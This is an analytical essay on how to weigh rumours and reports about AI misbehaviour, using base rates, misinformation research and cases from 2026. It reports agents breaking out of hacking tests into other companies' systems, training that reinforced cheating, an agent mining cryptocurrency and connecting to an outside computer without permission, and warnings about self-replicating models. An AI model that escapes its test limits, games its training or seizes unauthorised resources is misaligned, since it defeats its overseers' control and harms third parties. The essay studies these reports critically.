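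OpenAI's case is stronger evidence for H because its models got past barriers that people had put up on purpose. Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher quoted in Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), raised the main objection, that the breakout happened only because the company had deliberately turned off the safety guardrails. OpenAI's own figures partly support him. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings OpenAI's customers use. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that with the guardrails off, the test could not measure how well a company can align a model, but the barrier was supposed to hold whatever the model tried, and it failed.

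Others suspect advertising, including Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, who told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its model's advanced hacking skills conveniently promotes the model. This suspicion is a good reason to discount promotional language in a company's announcement, but Hugging Face had made the break-in public before OpenAI said anything, so it is a poor reason to doubt that the break-in happened.

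In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea that machines have their own agendas. He points out that Tesla's driving software, the protein-folding program AlphaFold and the Diplomacy-playing program Cicero are all powerful, yet nobody fears they will rebel. He blames a particular design, in which a program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and repeats the process for days with nobody watching. Language models produce plausible text, and stealing the answers is a plausible next step in a story about a hacking test, even though no junior engineer would think it acceptable. Newport compares this design to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog, and says that if the dog jumps the fence, the owner has been negligent and the dog has not "gone rogue".

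Newport is persuasive about negligence, but his argument weakens H less than it seems to, because H concerns what trained systems do, whether or not they have agendas. A commenter on his essay made much the same point, saying that people had been worried about exactly this kind of machine, one that pursues the goal it was given without regard for anything its makers forgot to specify. Newport's explanation also leaves out rewards. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model, and that the training then reinforced it. Imitating plausible text would not by itself produce that rise.

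His comparison does help with the choice of reference class. AlphaFold has a clean record and agents that can run programs and use the internet have a bad one, but neither record is much evidence about the other kind of system. The 2026 base rate comes from agents built on language models, mostly in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and a drone trained with a points system only partly fits that class.

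### How often is "often"?

Unlike Krakovna's list, Anthropic's review makes it possible to calculate a rate. It covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them led to a break-in, or about one run in 23,500. The behaviour is very rare per run, but companies run such tests in huge numbers. At the same rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins, and three of the leading AI companies had reported at least one by early August. The claim that "AI systems often do this" is therefore fairly close to true of companies over a year, though false of individual runs.

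The rate also varies greatly between models. The British government's AI Security Institute tested seven models under permissive conditions and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the test. According to Xinhua, 17 came from one Anthropic model and two from one OpenAI model, so the other five had none. An average across all seven would therefore be a poor guide to any one of them.

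METR documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count is useful, but it doesn't give a base rate because it has no denominator.

The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the company found all three within two days of starting its search on 23 July. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing. A count of public cases at the end of June would have included none of these incidents, so part of the sudden rise that summer came from more searching. News coverage distorts the impression further. Gwern argues in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* that people who follow the news collect examples that are usually true but add up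 to an ever less accurate picture, because outlets report striking events and neglect averages.

### Alexander's case for shrugging

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Against learning from dramatic events* that one more event should barely change a sound base rate. His example is whether Covid escaped from a laboratory. He imagines a person who thinks two theories equally likely, one in which a laboratory leak causes a pandemic in 33% of decades and another in which it does so in 10%. The person's overall estimate is therefore about 21% per decade. If investigators prove that Covid was a leak, the person's confidence in the first theory rises from 50% to about 76%, and the estimate for the next decade rises to 27.5%. If they prove it was not, the estimate falls to about 20%.

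He concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at a 27.5% risk should probably ban it at 20%, so the debate over Covid's origin hardly matters to that decision. He applies the same reasoning to terrorism. Before September 2001, people could have worked out from the record of smaller attacks that an enormous one would come every fifty years or so, and spent accordingly. When it came, they could have kept spending the same amount.

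The effect of one case depends on how much evidence the estimate already rests on. Suppose a reader's estimate is worth a past events in n past cases. One more confirmed event changes it like this:

a / n → (a + 1) / (n + 1)

Bayes' rule gives this result when the reader's uncertainty about the rate follows a beta distribution. The table compares two readers who estimate how often high-risk tests end with a system outside its limits. Both records are invented.

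| Evidence behind the estimate | Before | One more confirmed event | One more test without an event | A story about a test that never took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 10 tests | 10% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 21 events in 110 tests | 19.1% | 19.8% | 18.9% | 19.1% |

The reader with ten cases nearly doubles his estimate, while the reader with 110 cases moves by less than a percentage point. Both follow the same rule, so the difference comes entirely from what they knew beforehand.

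Only the last column applies to the drone story. Hamilton said in his correction that there had been no test, so the story adds nothing to either number. A test in which the drone behaved well would have counted as a case without an event.

Alexander admits that public life works differently. People who already want to act against a danger often struggle to organise until something dramatic happens and each of them sees that the others are ready too. This happened when the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein set off a wave of campaigning. Alexander thinks activists should use such moments, as long as they don't mistake the public mood for new information.

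### When a first case should change a lot

Alexander's argument requires a sound base rate, which may not exist for a new technology. He grants several exceptions, such as when an event reveals that a person's whole model was wrong, or when the person had thought the event so unlikely that a single instance justifies a big change in belief.

The events of summer 2026 surprised even several people who knew the field. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the incident "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Axios that even he and his co-authors had undersold how early such serious misbehaviour would appear. Both must have heard of the possibility before.

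Under Bayes' rule, one event can greatly change a person's estimate when he is unsure which of two very different rates is correct. In an illustrative case, a reader is 95% confident that agents break out of tests and into other companies only once in a thousand years, and gives the other 5% to the view that it happens in half of all years. His overall estimate for the coming year is 2.6%. One confirmed incident makes the second view about 96% likely and raises his estimate by 46 points, to 48%. A second incident the next year raises it by only two more points, to 50%.

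A person can therefore be right to change his views a lot after one report in July and very little after another in October, depending on whether he has already counted events of that kind. A confirmed simulation like Hamilton's would have been close to a first case in 2023. By the end of 2026, there are so many recorded cases of agents getting out of tests that even a true rumour of another adds little evidence about H. A confirmed report of a new kind of event, such as an agent that kept itself running on outside computers for months, would again be a first case.

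### How often rumours prove true

Researchers have measured the accuracy of rumours since the Second World War, and have found sets of rumours ranging from almost entirely true to mostly false. The psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia reviewed this work in *Rumor Psychology* (2007) and found that rumours inside established organisations tended to be accurate. The sociologist Theodore Caplow, who collected rumours in an American army unit during the war, reported that soldiers correctly heard of every major operation and change of station before the official announcement.

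Online rumours prove true less often, but how much less depends on how researchers choose them. Arkaitz Zubiaga and colleagues (2016) had journalists pick out rumours on Twitter as nine news events unfolded, including shootings and a plane crash. Of 330 rumours, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 were never settled. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) instead used rumours that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Of 2,448 rumours, 490 were true, 1,699 were false and 259 were mixed. True rumours made up 48% of the first collection and 20% of the second, largely because fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful.

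None of these figures is a suitable prior for a rumour about AI. Caplow's soldiers were talking about their own unit, could ask a clerk who had seen the orders, and would find out within weeks who had been right. Few people who pass on a story about an AI laboratory know anyone there, and the truth may stay secret for years. Rumours in breaking news concern things that many bystanders can see, such as whether the police have closed a street, but bystanders cannot see what an AI agent is doing inside a data centre. The accuracy figures also leave out rumours that nobody can settle, which is a serious omission for AI because so many would stay unsettled.

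Rumours are also hard to score when they combine a true core with a false or doubtful addition, as several AI stories did in 2026. Social media users claimed that AI had hacked the US National Security Agency (NSA). Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* connects the claim to a real article in *The Economist*, in which a senator passed on a general's remark about how quickly an Anthropic model had got into classified systems. In October the Canadian company Cohere reported that an Alibaba model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*, talk of corporate espionage soon faded, and researchers who looked at the evidence thought the behaviour was probably a leftover from untidy training. These stories count as accurate only if one scores the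 core rather than the part that made them spread.

### Andrew Yang's polluted internet

A claim by Andrew Yang, a former candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, has the same structure. He told the business channel CNBC on 16 September 2026 that he had met the head of an AI laboratory the day before. According to Yang, as quoted by Comic Sands, this person believed that the agents that got loose in July had planted self-replicating code all over the internet, and that new agents that came across it would start copying themselves. The person thought this had made the web useless for testing models and that companies would have to build synthetic versions of it, which was why they wanted a slowdown.

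Yang's account makes several claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Part of the account | What the public record holds |
|---|---|
| Agents left a test and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators all confirm it |
| Agents used public websites along the way | OpenAI confirms some of this; most of the sites that researchers found later remain untraced |
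| Agents planted code that makes other agents multiply | Nothing beyond one unnamed person's belief |
| The web is now unusable for testing | Nothing |
| This is why companies want a slowdown | OpenAI gives other reasons, chiefly security and doubts about its models' behaviour |

Yang said only that the lab head "has this belief", not that the lab head had seen any such code, so the rumour that reached CNBC's viewers may have begun as a guess. The lab head is unnamed, so nobody can ask. Part of what the lab head may have noticed also has an ordinary explanation. After July, OpenAI restricted its models' internet access and built more isolated test environments, which could easily look to a competitor like a retreat from a contaminated web.

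This example applies the base rates using made-up figures. The confirmed incidents make the planted code more plausible than it would have been in 2023, so the example starts with a prior of 0.5%. If the code were real, there might be a 60% chance that some lab head would talk and some public figure would repeat it by mid-September. If it were not, the chance of a story like this is still perhaps 10%, since there are many lab heads, they speculate, and the summer had given them plenty of material. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the claim's probability to about 3%. Researchers were already searching the web for traces of these agents. If they had a 70% chance of finding and reporting such code had it been everywhere, the lack of any such report lowers the probability to about 0.9%.

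Critics reached the same verdict, some for better reasons than others. The website Gadget Review, in a fact-check quoted by Comic Sands, found none of the story in the public record and distinguished the confirmed use of public websites from the alleged planting of code. A safety specialist cited in *Conversaciones sobre la seguridad de la IA se vuelven virales*, from the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3, called the problem unlikely at best and added that researchers could filter out such code if they found it. The conservative site Townhall called the story "wildly untrue", arguing partly that models lack the access and permissions to act on outside systems. That argument no longer held after July, when agents obtained access that nobody had granted them. Townhall also cited a man who had jokingly posted an instruction on X telling any AI that read it to replicate itself, after which nothing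 happened, but a single joke post is weak evidence. Townhall was probably right but for a bad reason, like the sceptics Mowshowitz criticised in 2023.

Four weeks later, Anthropic warned that small AI models might be only months from copying themselves across internet-connected household devices, but the details give Yang's claim little support. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that small models could do many of the steps but could not reliably complete the whole process, and that stronger models did so in simplified tests with some security removed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the warning, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, though other experts shared the concern. The warning is a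 reason to think self-replicating AI more likely to appear, but it describes laboratory experiments and contains no evidence that the agents of July had left anything behind.

### Why real incidents breed both kinds of rumour

Real incidents produce more true rumours, because there is more to leak and more reporters are asking. The Information's story about Meta, which was correct, came out after two similar cases had already made the subject news. But real incidents also make false rumours easier to invent and to believe. They supply names, dates and details to borrow, and a story that would have sounded silly a year earlier now resembles something in the newspaper. Cadena 3 remarks that the real incidents seem so fictional that any scenario sounds plausible.

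People also become readier to believe rumours when a company's first account leaves out most of what happened, as when one or two agents turned out to be 700, because they learn that the official version may be incomplete. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed six previously unknown cases on the day of Yang's interview. In Gadget Review's view, when companies' reports are accurate but incomplete, second-hand accounts from unnamed sources fill the gaps.

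A rumour deserves more trust in an eventful year only if true rumours have increased faster than false ones. If a quiet year has two real incidents, one of which leaks, and four invented stories, one rumour in five is true. In a busier year with 20 real incidents, ten of which leak, the true share would be 40% with 15 invented stories, 20% with 40, and 10% with 90. The last figure is half the quiet year's share, even though real incidents are ten times as common. Nobody has counted the invented stories of 2026, so we don't know which of these cases that year resembled.

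## What experiments show about belief in false stories

A reader who hears a false story and then a correction he fully trusts should end up with almost the same beliefs as someone who heard neither. Remaining doubt about the correction can justify a difference, and so can anything he learned by thinking the story through. Since the 1980s psychologists have tested how people respond to such corrections. They often find that a corrected story still influences people, but their estimates of the effect range from large to barely detectable, and in some recent experiments they have found none.

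### The warehouse fire experiments

Much of this research grew out of one invented news story. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 University of Michigan students a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. Two groups read in the fifth message that a closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. One group read a correction in the next message saying the closet had been empty, and the other didn't read it until the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

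The students later answered ten questions that required them to draw conclusions, such as why the fire was so intense. On average, the control group gave 1.3 answers that fitted careless storage of flammable materials. The late-correction group gave 3.5 and the immediate-correction group gave 4.0, which was not a statistically significant difference. Yet everyone in the late-correction group and 91% of the immediate-correction group remembered the correction. The pattern was the same when the few who had forgotten it were left out. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

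The immediate group had almost no time to build on the false detail before the correction arrived, so the detail probably influenced them afterwards, when they needed something to explain the fire. The experiment shows that the detail still had some influence after the correction, but not how much the correction reduced it, because every group that read about the paint also read a correction.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. The group that had read the false detail gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers involving the paint and gas. The control group gave 15.8, close to the 15 an even split would give.

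The usual measure of such a difference is d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Here d was 0.69, less than half the 1.52 in an experiment of the same design that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.29, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Two earlier online versions found no difference, but their control groups read a correction that mentioned the paint and gas, which may have given them the same idea.

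### How much influence remains

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not quite eliminate the effect of false information. The remaining effect was a correlation of −.05 (a d of about 0.1) and was only just statistically significant (p = .045). By this estimate, people who trust a correction come close, on average, to following Bayes' rule.

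Researchers disagree about such figures partly because they compare different groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who never heard a claim give it a 20% chance of being true, people who heard it give it 60%, and people who heard it with a correction give it 40%. The correction has undone half of the claim's 40-point effect. Researchers who compare the corrected group with the misled group will conclude that corrections work, while those who compare it with the group that never heard the claim will conclude that false information persists.

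A dispute in *Nature Human Behaviour* concerned this point. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Their measure combined the two comparisons, counting what the correction removed as positive and what it left as negative, so it would be zero in the example above. Critics led by L. H. Butler objected that other scientists were citing the result as proof that corrections do almost nothing. Chan and Albarracín defended the measure in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), but gave the effect of corrections by itself as d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). This effect is real but much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 in a 2017 meta-analysis that covered more than science.

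Published studies of corrections seem to be missing cases where the correction failed, and published studies of persistence seem to be missing cases where little of the false belief persisted. If so, both literatures exaggerate their effects, and someone who has read only the persistence studies will think people are more stubborn than they are.

False stories invented for experiments are also easier to correct than those that circulate in the real world. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a meta-analysis of 65 results, measured the correlation between receiving a correction and believing less of the false claim. It was .48 for claims that researchers had made up and .14 for claims from the real world. The drone story belongs with the real-world claims because its readers already had views about AI and the military.

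### Denying the cause and denying the event

In the warehouse experiments, the fire did happen within the story and only its cause was in doubt. The correction of the drone story removed the whole event, so a reader who accepts that there was no simulation has no operator's death to explain.

Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) told participants that a man had done something bad, such as kicking his dog in the head, and then withdrew the claim for some of them. The withdrawn claim still affected opinions of the man in one experiment, but participants discounted it fully in the other two.

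In the second study, *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado had 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read about a politician whom one prosecutor accused of taking a bribe and another cleared. The accusation raised belief in the bribe by about eight points on a scale from 0 to 100. After the correction, belief returned to within three points of its starting level, whichever party the politician belonged to. The remaining differences were not statistically significant, but because the accusation raised belief by only about eight points, a lingering effect of one or two points would be hard to detect among 200 people.

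These results suggest that people find it easier to stop believing in a false event than in a false cause, but the studies also asked different kinds of questions. Sanna and colleagues asked directly how likely the bribe was, which invites people to think of the correction. Johnson and Seifert asked about smoke and explosions, and their students may have used the paint to explain these without considering whether they still believed it was there.

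### A gap in the account of events

The most popular explanation for continued influence is that people build a mental account of what happened and dislike leaving gaps in it. If the closet held no paint or gas, the fire is left unexplained. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, tested this idea against the simpler one that the false detail is just fresh in the mind. Participants kept using the detail when it helped explain the event, but not when the story mentioned it only in passing or when an unrelated task brought it to mind. The effect also shrank when the correction supplied another plausible cause.

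Until recently the evidence for this explanation was indirect. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tried to observe the mental account directly. They gave 435 people in Britain a report about dead fish in a river, in which one person blamed illegal dumping by a drug company and another said there was no evidence for this. Each speaker was either a journalist with a good record or a blogger with a bad one. After each statement, participants answered nine questions about what had happened and what would follow. At least 45 minutes later, they rated how far they agreed with the accusation and its implications.

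When participants knew in advance who was speaking, they relied on the accusation more if it came from the journalist and less if the journalist had withdrawn it. The accuser's credibility accounted for about 14% of the variation in final agreement, and the corrector's for about 12%. When participants learned who the speakers were only after taking in each statement, credibility made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that people base their judgements on the account they built while reading. Answers to the nine questions after the correction predicted final agreement fairly well (a correlation of .57), although some of that correlation must come from asking similar things twice.

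Under Bayes' rule, a person who learns after reading an accusation that it came from an unreliable blogger should discount it as much as someone who knew from the start. Participants who did not yet know the source also accepted the accusation about as readily as those who knew it came from the good journalist. Many readers of the drone story were in the same position, because they first saw it stated as fact and only later learned that it rested on one man's remarks at a conference.

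### Familiarity mistaken for truth

People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for accuracy. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) showed participants fabricated headlines as they had appeared on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made it seem more accurate later in the same session and a week later. This happened even when labels said that fact-checkers contested the story, although participants found few of these headlines believable overall.

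Lyons (2023) found the same effect outside the laboratory, in three national surveys of Americans who rated actual political headlines. Half of the headlines appeared again about two weeks later, and people then rated these as more accurate. The effect was strongest in people over 60, especially for false headlines, but the differences between age groups were small.

Pennycook and colleagues found no effect of repetition for entirely implausible statements, an exception that Flynn and Li also stress in *Prior exposure to misinformation increases its perceived accuracy*. Other psychologists dispute this exception. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* cites work by Lisa Fazio and colleagues to support the view that repetition makes claims seem truer whether or not they are plausible. Both measurements could be correct, because if nearly everyone gives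 an absurd statement the lowest possible rating, a small rise in belief will not show on the scale. The dispute matters little for the drone story, which many readers, and Hamilton himself, thought plausible.

In these experiments, the experimenter repeated headlines regardless of whether they were true, so any rise in belief from the repetition was a mistake. It was also a mistake to believe the drone simulation story more because several outlets had copied the same remarks. Judging a claim's accuracy on first reading may protect against this error. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, doing so stopped later repetition from making claims seem truer. It should help less with a claim about a secret military test, because most readers have no relevant knowledge to check it against.

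### Ease of recall mistaken for frequency

A vivid story can also distort a reader's idea of how often such things happen. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they asked people whether letters such as K appear more often at the start of English words or in third place. K is more common in third place, but most people chose the start, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

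Someone estimating how often AI systems turn on their operators may do the same. They quickly recall the drone story but none of the many training runs in which nothing happened. They may remember that the story was false and still feel more strongly that such events are common. This would affect their belief in the general claim (H) without any lingering belief in the event (E).

Experiments on corrected stories give little direct support to the idea that a refuted story can inflate people's estimates of how common such events are. In Johnson and Seifert's 1994 study, bringing the false detail to mind was not enough to make people use it. But Johnson and Seifert asked about the cause of one fire, not how common such fires are, so their finding doesn't settle the question.

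### Imagining that a falsehood could have been true

The psychologist Daniel Effron has studied people who never believed a false claim. He started with the false statement that Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration had drawn the largest crowd ever. According to Behavioral Scientist's *When We Don't Find Lying Immoral*, Trump's spokespeople implied that the crowd would have been bigger in better weather or with looser security. This suggestion invites people to imagine a world in which the false claim would have been true.

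In Bownds (2018), *How not to mind if someone is lying*, Effron describes giving 2,783 Americans political claims and telling them, correctly, that the claims were false. Some claims appealed to Trump's supporters and others to his opponents. Effron (2018), in *It could have been true*, reports that when a falsehood suited participants' politics, thinking about how it could have been true made telling it seem less unethical. They then judged that a politician who told it was a better person and deserved less punishment.

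In six later studies, researchers asked 3,607 participants from 59 countries to imagine that a falsehood might *become* true. Participants again judged it less harshly, and were also more willing to share it on social media. Neuroscience News' *Lies That 'Might' Eventually Come True Seem Less Unethical* attributes this to a stronger belief in the statement's broader meaning, though participants still knew the statement itself was false. Asking them to think carefully first did not remove the effect.

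Readers may respond to the drone story in the same way. If they defend it as plausible, their acceptance of H may be leading them to excuse a false report. Effron's experiments measure that kind of leniency, but they do not show that people come to believe an event happened when they know it did not.

The later studies bear on H because the broader meaning of a false story is often a general claim like H. Imagining that a drone attacks its operator can legitimately raise a reader's belief in H if the reader works out something new by doing so. But the political pattern in Effron's results is a reason for caution. How easily a falsehood could have been true does not depend on whose side it helps, so a reader who finds "it could have happened" persuasive only for stories that suit him is probably not following an argument.

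### Which corrections work best

If people keep false details to fill a gap, a correction should give them something else to fill it. This is the best supported advice in the field, though even a good alternative seldom removes all of the influence. In Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis, corrections that appealed to coherence had one of the larger effects, with a correlation of .55. Rebuttals after the fact (.38) worked better than warnings in advance (.16). A detailed warning can still help. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation (2010)*, people relied less on retracted information after learning how the continued influence effect works.

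Correcting the drone story with "the Air Force has not conducted any such simulation" leaves readers wondering why Colonel Hamilton said it had. It would be better to say that Hamilton described someone else's thought experiment as though it had happened, and that a condensed write-up then presented it as a test.

Repeating a false claim once, next to its correction, now seems to help the correction, probably because readers notice the contradiction. Fact-checkers once worried that repeating a claim to deny it would make it more familiar and so more believable. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, seemed to find this effect with vaccine myths, but a 2023 replication did not. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 people reading pairs of short news articles. Readers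 put extra effort into passages that corrected a cause given earlier. They read faster when the correction reminded them of the original claim, which the researchers take as a sign that readers could fit the new information in more easily.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work best when they come from the person who made the false claim. They work less well when the original source was credible, when people heard the claim several times first, and when the correction came late. Hamilton withdrew the story himself, which should have helped, but he was a credible source, and thousands of people had read several versions of his story by then.

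Age seems to affect how well corrections work less than many people assume. *The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions (2026)* found no significant effect of age among 259 online participants aged 21 to 79, after accounting for how well they had taken in the material. In a second group of 143 people aged 56 to 92, corrections became less effective at the oldest ages.

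None of these experiments used a story about AI, so applying them to the drone story takes some guesswork. One anecdote comes from Axbom, who noticed soon after the correction that people were still citing the drone story in writing and in talks, and thought they found it too good to give up. But those people may never have seen the correction. Participants in experiments on continued influence all read the correction, so those experiments don't measure how many people a correction fails to reach.

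### When lingering influence is reasonable

Experimenters usually treat any influence a story keeps after a correction as a mistake. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that it need not be one, because a story and its correction are conflicting testimony and the story may come from the more reliable source. For example, the reader who still gave the drone simulation a 5% chance after both official statements would count as showing continued influence, even though he had followed Bayes' rule exactly.

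Desai and colleagues tested 101 people and found that, as a group, they accepted the assumptions that make this reasoning valid. They also trusted both sources less after the sources contradicted each other. But very few individuals managed the full calculation. So rational doubt can explain why the average response looks sensible, but this doesn't show that most people reasoned their way to it.

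It is still unclear how much continued influence comes from people doubting the correction. O'Rear and Radvansky's *Failure to accept retractions* examined whether some readers are unwilling to accept a correction, and Sanna and colleagues cite it as evidence that the effect arises only in people who disbelieve the correction. Other experimenters have found that belief in the correction matters, but that considerable influence can remain even when participants rate the correction as highly credible. Doubt also cannot explain why participants in the dead fish experiment ignored what they learned late about the speakers.

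### How a study could tell the causes apart

A study of AI rumours would need to distinguish between doubt about the correction, a lesson learned from the story, and plain error. It could randomly assign people to four groups and ask each how likely H is. The results in this table are invented.

| What the group reads | Average probability given to H |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the drone | 30% |
| The drone story, presented as a hypothetical from the start | 36% |
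| The drone story as fact, then the correction | 41% |
| The drone story as fact, with no correction | 50% |

The correction removed nine of the 20 points the story added, leaving 11. The hypothetical adds six points without anyone believing in the event, so about six of the 11 may come from thinking about the scenario. To estimate how much of the other five comes from doubt, the researchers would ask participants how likely E still is, how likely such an officer would be to tell and then withdraw the story if it were true and if it were false, and how much a real incident would change their view of H. Sanna and colleagues used similar questions to calculate what each person should believe by that person's own standards. If the calculation attributed two points to doubt, the remaining three would probably be error.

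The six points may not all reflect insight, because a vivid hypothetical can also mislead. A fifth group could read the argument about scoring in plain steps, with no drone or colonel. If the hypothetical moved people much further than the plain argument did, the researchers would need to find out whether the difference came from better understanding or from the excitement of the story. It would help to ask participants to explain the argument and name a design in which it would fail.

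Other questions could identify the source of the three points. If people are filling a gap, a correction that explains why Hamilton told the story should reduce the error more than a bare denial. If familiarity is the cause, the error should grow when people see the story several times. If ease of recall is the cause, people should overestimate how often systems attack their operators even when they are sure this case never happened. The researchers should ask both direct and indirect questions, and repeat them some weeks later, when participants may remember the story better than the correction.

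Such a study would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a three-point difference between them, if individual answers typically varied by about 25 points around the average, which is another invented figure. Each group would be 25 times the size of the whole French replication of the warehouse experiment.

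## How forums, markets and fact-checkers treat unconfirmed and false stories

Participants in those experiments read a correction within minutes of the false story. People who follow AI news may wait months for one, and in the meantime forums, prediction markets and incident databases have to deal with the story. In March 2026, all three dealt with the same passage from a Chinese research paper.

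### What the ROME paper reports

*Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang et al., 2025) introduces ROME, an AI agent that a team affiliated with the technology company Alibaba built for programming and other computer tasks. Most of the paper is about training methods. The passage that later became famous is on page 15, in a part about safety.

According to that passage, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers early one morning, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining (using computers to earn digital money). The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the violations recurred over several runs, they compared the times with their own logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. They also found in the logs that the agent itself had started the steps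 that led to the traffic, and that it had connected to an outside computer without permission. The agent had not been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

The report (R) is stronger here than in the drone story. The researchers were describing their own system in writing, had records to consult, and considered ordinary explanations first. But the passage doesn't include an extract from the logs, a count of the episodes, an estimate of how much the agent mined, or a description of its tasks.

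It is also unclear which model misbehaved. The passage attributes the behaviour to training on rewards, but it appears in the part of the paper about collecting data, and the team says it used the resulting safety examples in later training. The team produced training examples for ROME by having other models, including Anthropic's Claude, work through practice tasks. One forum reader suggested that the mining happened at that stage and did not involve ROME. If so, the event claim (E) would name the wrong model. This would barely weaken the general claim (H), because companies train those other models on rewards too.

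### What reporters added

The paper went online on 31 December 2025, but almost nobody commented on the passage for two months. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), it suddenly became well known because Alexander Long, the head of an AI research firm, posted it on X as an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report".

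The story grew as it spread. On 7 March, Axios ran the headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), but the article's text described an agent "attempting" to mine. The Block added a motive, writing that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The paper describes no such decision. It calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reward training, but does not explain the phrase.

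On 9 March, Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the story to an old argument in AI safety, that a powerful AI with almost any goal will seek survival and power because both help it reach that goal. The security news site SC Media reported that the agent got into corporate digital wallets and authorised payments, neither of which is in the paper.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* was more careful about motive. It said that ROME had not consciously chosen to go rogue and that nobody knew what had triggered the mining. But it also said that the behaviour did not appear during training. This was apparently a misreading of the researchers' remark that they learned of the behaviour from the firewall before they saw anything in their training data.

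Axios and The Block both asked Alibaba for comment and got no immediate reply. All of the coverage therefore relied on the same few paragraphs, and a reader who saw the story in five places still had only one source for it.

### The argument over "confirmed"

A forum post that month announced the "first confirmed instance" of a language model going rogue for instrumental reasons, meaning that it misbehaved in order to achieve some other goal. Its author considered the case a landmark because the agent had misbehaved unexpectedly during ordinary work, whereas in earlier examples a model had written a few alarming sentences in a scene contrived by researchers. According to the post, the agent had concluded that money would help it finish its task.

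One reader voted the post down for overstating the findings. He objected that nobody had confirmed the event, and that the paper neither defined nor justified the cause it suggested. Another pointed out that the agent might have lost track of a long task, invented an unrelated goal, and mined to pursue it. The post's author replied that this would still count, because an ape that buys shoes has learned to use money as much as one that buys a banana.

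The reply works against the second reader but not against the first. An ape in a shop has visibly exchanged money for something, but the paper gives no evidence that the agent meant to spend what it mined, or that it wanted money at all. A language model might produce mining software simply because its training data contained a lot of it.

Forum readers also considered explanations in which the agent was not at fault. An intruder might have planted instructions for it, an employee might have used it to mine for himself, or the researchers might have made the story up. The post's author could not believe that competent researchers would miss either of the first two, but another reader found that easy to believe. On the third, the author argued that people who invent a story for attention don't bury it on page 15. That is a good argument, because researchers who wanted attention would probably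 have promoted the story.

Another reader brought up China's ban on cryptocurrency mining. The ban would give an employee who had been mining illegally a strong reason to let an agent take the blame, but it would also discourage a company from inventing a story about illegal mining on its own servers.

A follow-up then appeared on X, and forum readers attributed it to Alibaba. Like the paper, it said a model had acted without instructions, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile on most other points.

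| Question | The paper | The follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent's task? | Not stated | A security audit, looking into unusual processor use on a server |
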